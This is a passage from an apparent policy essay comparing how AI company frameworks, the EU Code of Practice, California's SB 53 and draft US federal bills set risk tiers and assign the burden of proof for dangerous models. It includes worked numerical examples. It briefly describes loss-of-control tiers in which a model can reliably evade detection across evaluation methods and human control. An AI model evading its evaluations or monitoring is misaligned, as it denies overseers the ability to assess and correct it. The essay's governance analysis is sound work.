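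Failures are also weak evidence. A model that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, using the same equation as the rule of three. Scores on this network rose by up to 59% when models could use ten times as much computing power, with no sign of levelling off, so a criminal with a larger budget than the testers may succeed with a model that failed the test.

### No number yet for biological weapons

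Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not set a minimum threshold. Researchers can correct a bad estimate for cyberattacks by comparing it with breach reports. But there is almost no record of sophisticated modern biological attacks, so nobody can check estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage.

They divide an attack into six stages: planning, getting materials, altering the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. Multiplying the chances for all the stages can make the risk look too small, since an attacker may have several ways to complete one of them. If there are three independent ways to get the materials, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

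1 − 0.8³ = 49%

An analyst who considers only one of those ways would understate the chance of completing that stage by more than half.

Anterola and colleagues suggest basing a future threshold on many simulations of the attack, using experts' estimates for each stage. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success in the 90th percentile of the simulations. The increase would also have to come mainly from the physical stages, because models already do very well on tests of planning. Experts have not yet produced the estimates for those stages.

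The proposal therefore assigns no tier to a model in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues describe this result as a diagnosis of what to measure next, which is useful to researchers. But a company about to release a model needs a tier now, and the worst-case rule provides one by keeping the model in the higher tier if the path to harm is credible.

### AI research: a limit on speed

For models that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on speed rather than estimated harm, because such models could worsen many other dangers and there are no past cases from which to model how that harm would occur. A model meets the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

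They chose this figure so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted it. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's was twice the usual rate for a year. If "several" means three, both produce the same amount of progress beyond the trend:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

(2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That rate of about 44 points a year is about 2.7 times the past trend of 16, but below the proposed threshold.

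The two thresholds are equivalent only for those exact durations. If a company kept up 2.7 times the trend for a year, it would gain 20 months of extra progress, more than the 12 months that both thresholds represent. But it would not meet the proposed minimum, which requires five times the trend.

The measure also reacts slowly, because a new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. Anterola and colleagues call this slowness conservative, in the sense that companies should find the threshold easy to accept, but it is the opposite of a cautious assumption about danger.

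### What companies say about acceptable risk

Companies would have to state how much risk they accept before anyone could hold them to a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

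A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. This suggests both that the methods for assessing risk are immature and that companies are reluctant to commit themselves.

The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Three of the review's six authors also helped write both the Oxford memo and the six-step method, so a low score partly reflects how far a company is from an approach the reviewers favour. However, a reader who prefers the worst-case rule would also want companies to define severe harm clearly.

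### Whether an estimate counts as support

Some parts of the cyber calculation have much better support than others. The $500 billion baseline draws on surveys of victims and spending on security, although its range is wide. The 60% success rate was measured in ten trials on a simulated network with no real defenders. The effect of vetting customers is a guess, so an estimate that needs all three figures has no better support than that guess.

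Expert panels can replace such guesses. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own. Steve Barrett and colleagues used this method in 2025 to estimate how much AI helps with ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Human experts checked the estimates for only this one of the team's nine cyberattack scenarios.

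A Delphi study is a documented method of expert judgement, so its results can count as support. For cyberattacks, later incident data can also show whether the experts were right. A panel on biological weapons can explain its reasoning just as carefully, but it has no past attacks to check its answers against. In the nearest test so far, the forecasters and experts whom Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated novices' success in the laboratory trial about fivefold. A policy should therefore require some evidence that a method works on similar questions before using it to lower a tier.

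Collman and colleagues defend estimates on the grounds that a written guess is better than an unstated one. Koessler and colleagues add that every decision to release a model implies some view of how much risk is acceptable. If that view stays hidden, outsiders can't notice when the company relaxes it. Readers can see the sevenfold gap in the cyber calculation only because Anterola and colleagues wrote down both figures. The worst-case rule also relies on hidden judgements, because someone has to decide which harms are credible.

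This is a strong argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for using them to lower a tier. Koessler and colleagues themselves warn that a company may produce an artificially low estimate with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that no one person controls the final estimate. Even then, if five assessors each halve their estimate to please the company, the product of their estimates would be 32 times too low (2⁵).

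A policy could limit the damage from unreliable estimates of harm by letting untested estimates raise a model's tier but never lower it. A company might still understate its estimates to avoid moving up, but it could not use them to escape safeguards that a capability threshold already required.

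## Laws and codes: who must prove what

A company that writes its own safety policy also judges its own evidence. A law can have someone else judge it, and has to settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. European and American lawmakers have settled this differently.

### Tiers and margins in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the cut-off as 10²⁵ training operations, low enough to include every leading model at the time. The Act presumes that a model above this line poses a systemic risk, and a company that disagrees must argue for an exception.

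Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, set out one way to comply in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must base the tiers on the model's capabilities. It may add risk estimates but cannot replace capabilities with them.

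METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for a danger that nobody can measure. Companies that sign the European code must set thresholds for the four listed risks even if nobody can measure them, but for any other risk they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

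Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may use words instead of numbers. One of the code's examples pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A company without evidence for a probability can therefore still write one down, and the code contains no instruction to assume the worst instead.

It comes closest in a recital on the precautionary principle, for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". But the only stated consequence is that companies should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This may add a risk to the list without moving any model up a tier.

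The safety margin has more effect. A company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. It must consider, for instance, whether the model will improve after the tests, whether the testers drew out its full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been.

Take METR's eight-hour tier, and suppose that a company's earlier tests understated its models by a factor of up to 1.5. It also expects better tools to double the length of challenge the model can solve before the next assessment. With a margin for both, the tier begins at

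8 ÷ (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 hours

so a model that solves three-hour challenges already needs the stronger safeguards. The code prescribes no size for the margin, only that it be "appropriate", and a company that has never checked its old tests has no factor of 1.5 to use.

### The decision to proceed

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. It sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification, including the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

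Outside evaluators must also test the model. If a company cannot find qualified ones, for example after a public call of 20 business days, it may go ahead without them but must count their absence as extra uncertainty.

The developer bears the burden of proof but is also the first judge of whether it has met that burden. It writes its own definition of acceptable risk and can finish it as late as two weeks before release, when it may already know how the model scored. The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release. It normally receives the report by the release date, and sometimes up to 15 business days later.

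### Models similar to ones already judged safe

Samwald and colleagues allow a lighter route for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares the new model with a reference model and must meet three conditions:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that add no material risk.
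- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip the outside evaluations. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the report updates otherwise due every six months. It still has to report to the AI Office.

Comparing a model with a safe reference model saves a lot of repeated work on minor variants, and a model weaker than a safe one is probably safe. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A company can use one that never went through the code's assessment if it was on sale before the code came out in July 2025, the company knows it well, and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A lack of evidence about such a model's risks therefore works in the company's favour.

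Small differences can also add up, because a newly approved model can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. If a company dismisses a 2% improvement as minor ten times in a row, the last model is 22% better than the first. The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in these comparisons, which would help if the AI Office checked new models against the original reference. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

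### What the Commission can enforce

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code is voluntary and binds neither companies nor courts, although the Commission has approved it. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they can count on "increased trust". Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, which is binding.

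The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also carries a burden of proof. To fine a company for a poor risk assessment, it must show that the company broke its duties intentionally or through negligence, but it need not show that the model would have hurt anyone. It needs more evidence to request extra safeguards because of the risk itself, since its own evaluation must first have raised a serious and well-founded concern.

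### How OpenAI filled in the tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the public summary of the company's European framework and the framework California requires. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

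OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework.

The tiers for loss of control show that some dangers are hard to measure. A model in Tier 2 does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so it might also evade the tests that would put it in that tier. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer "reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control", so the tier's definition depends partly on what the company cannot rule out. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

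OpenAI published no tiers for harmful manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release deals with this risk better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for an influence campaign, which may become visible only when many accounts start posting the same thing. But the European code requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation, so OpenAI appears to fall short of it unless the company's full framework includes tiers for manipulation.

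OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it. Its framework cites these decisions as an example of its safety margins, so regulators can now read about the practice, but OpenAI does not promise to continue it.

### California requires an explanation

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

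The definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. A developer could argue that a risk of unknown probability is not "material", and the act does not require the developer to assume otherwise.

Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that the bill set no particular standards but required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce them. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent.

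A developer can therefore comply by explaining that it doesn't know the probability of a disaster, and then release the model. The old American rule on environmental impact statements also let agencies go ahead after disclosing what they didn't know, but it made them analyse the worst case first. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer has some reason to admit ignorance rather than invent a low figure.

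### The federal draft and its rival

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

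Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other agency could act on its own.

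Anthropic confirmed that the draft bill reflected the policy proposals it had published in June. In them, the company argued that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate" (Anthropic, 2026). The bill would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which is consistent with that position only if the federal law is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. Semafor reported in September that three senators were drafting another bill on catastrophic risks.

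The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same levels of harm but would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to a judge first. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

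The House bill also defines "imminent" broadly, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. If a model on sale today can help people build a weapon, the risk may already be present even if an attack would take a year to prepare. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who took "imminent" to mean that an attack was close would leave the same model on the market.

### One model under each text

Suppose a large American company has trained a model that outscores virologists on written tests. Biologists can describe each step by which someone could use it to start a deadly epidemic, and they can give evidence for each step. A laboratory trial was inconclusive, and nobody can justify an estimate of the probability of such an attack or put bounds on it. The worst-case rule would put this model in the higher tier.

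| Text | What the company must do | If the probability stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| European code | Assign a tier with a margin, get outside tests and justify the risk to the AI Office | Stronger safeguards or no release, unless the company can defend a lower tier |
| OpenAI's framework | Test the model and document why the remaining risk is acceptable | Higher tier, if OpenAI follows its past practice |
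| California's act | Publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessment | Release allowed |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a risk assessment and hire a licensed outside verifier | Release allowed, but the Secretary may be able to suspend the model for up to 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Publish a report and undergo periodic outside evaluation | Release allowed unless a judge finds an imminent risk |

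The European result depends on how seriously the company takes the margin. It could label the risk "unlikely" and choose the lower tier, and the AI Office would have to challenge that judgement after the release. But the company would still have to justify the lower tier in writing, and a lack of proof that the model is dangerous would be a weak justification.

Under Anthropic's draft, the same argument would probably keep the model on sale. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and an inconclusive study is weak evidence of that.

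The effect of the FRONTIER Act is harder to predict. The outside verifier must assess whether the company's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The verifier must therefore apply an expected-value test without a probability estimate. It has a reason to be cautious, because it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to fall short.

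### Reasons for making the state prove danger

On 12 June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company blocked access for all users. It restored access on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that the government acted on a claim that someone could get past a model's safeguards, and that it gave customers no notice and followed no formal process. The Cato Institute complained that officials gave no public explanation.

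If officials can stop a model whenever its danger is unknown, they can stop almost any advanced model and choose which companies to spare. The government had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company had a particular interest in having a judge review the administration's decisions. The Cato Institute also warns, writing about an earlier version of the House bill, that audits and disclosure duties could push developers to restrict the lawful speech their models produce.

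The June shutdown is a strong argument for requiring written reasons, a hearing and a time limit, but a weaker one for making the government prove imminent danger before it acts. The FRONTIER Act would provide those three protections and still let the Secretary act on a preliminary determination.

### Reasons for making the developer prove safety

The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who know where the tests fell short, while the authorities may have none of these before release. If the authorities can act only on evidence of imminent danger, a developer that avoids looking for danger leaves them unable to act. Anthropic's draft reduces this problem by requiring outside evaluation, though evaluators may hesitate to report bad news if the companies that pay them also decide whether to rehire them.

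A court order may also come too late. An evaluator has up to 72 hours to report a danger, Commerce then has to prepare a case, and a judge has to hear it. That delay may be tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off, but if the company has published the weights, no order can retrieve the copies.

The 45-day provisional order in the House bill suits cases where a short delay is enough to get an answer. OpenAI, for example, settled Astra's tier in 25 days. The laboratory trial with novices needed eight weeks for the sessions alone, so a 45-day order would have lapsed before the trial ended.

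A legislature can impose both burdens by requiring developers to justify a release beforehand and officials to give evidence before they withdraw a model that people already depend on. The AI Act comes fairly close to this. The American proposals contain much of the second requirement but not the first, so the hypothetical model could go on sale before anyone had proved anything about it.
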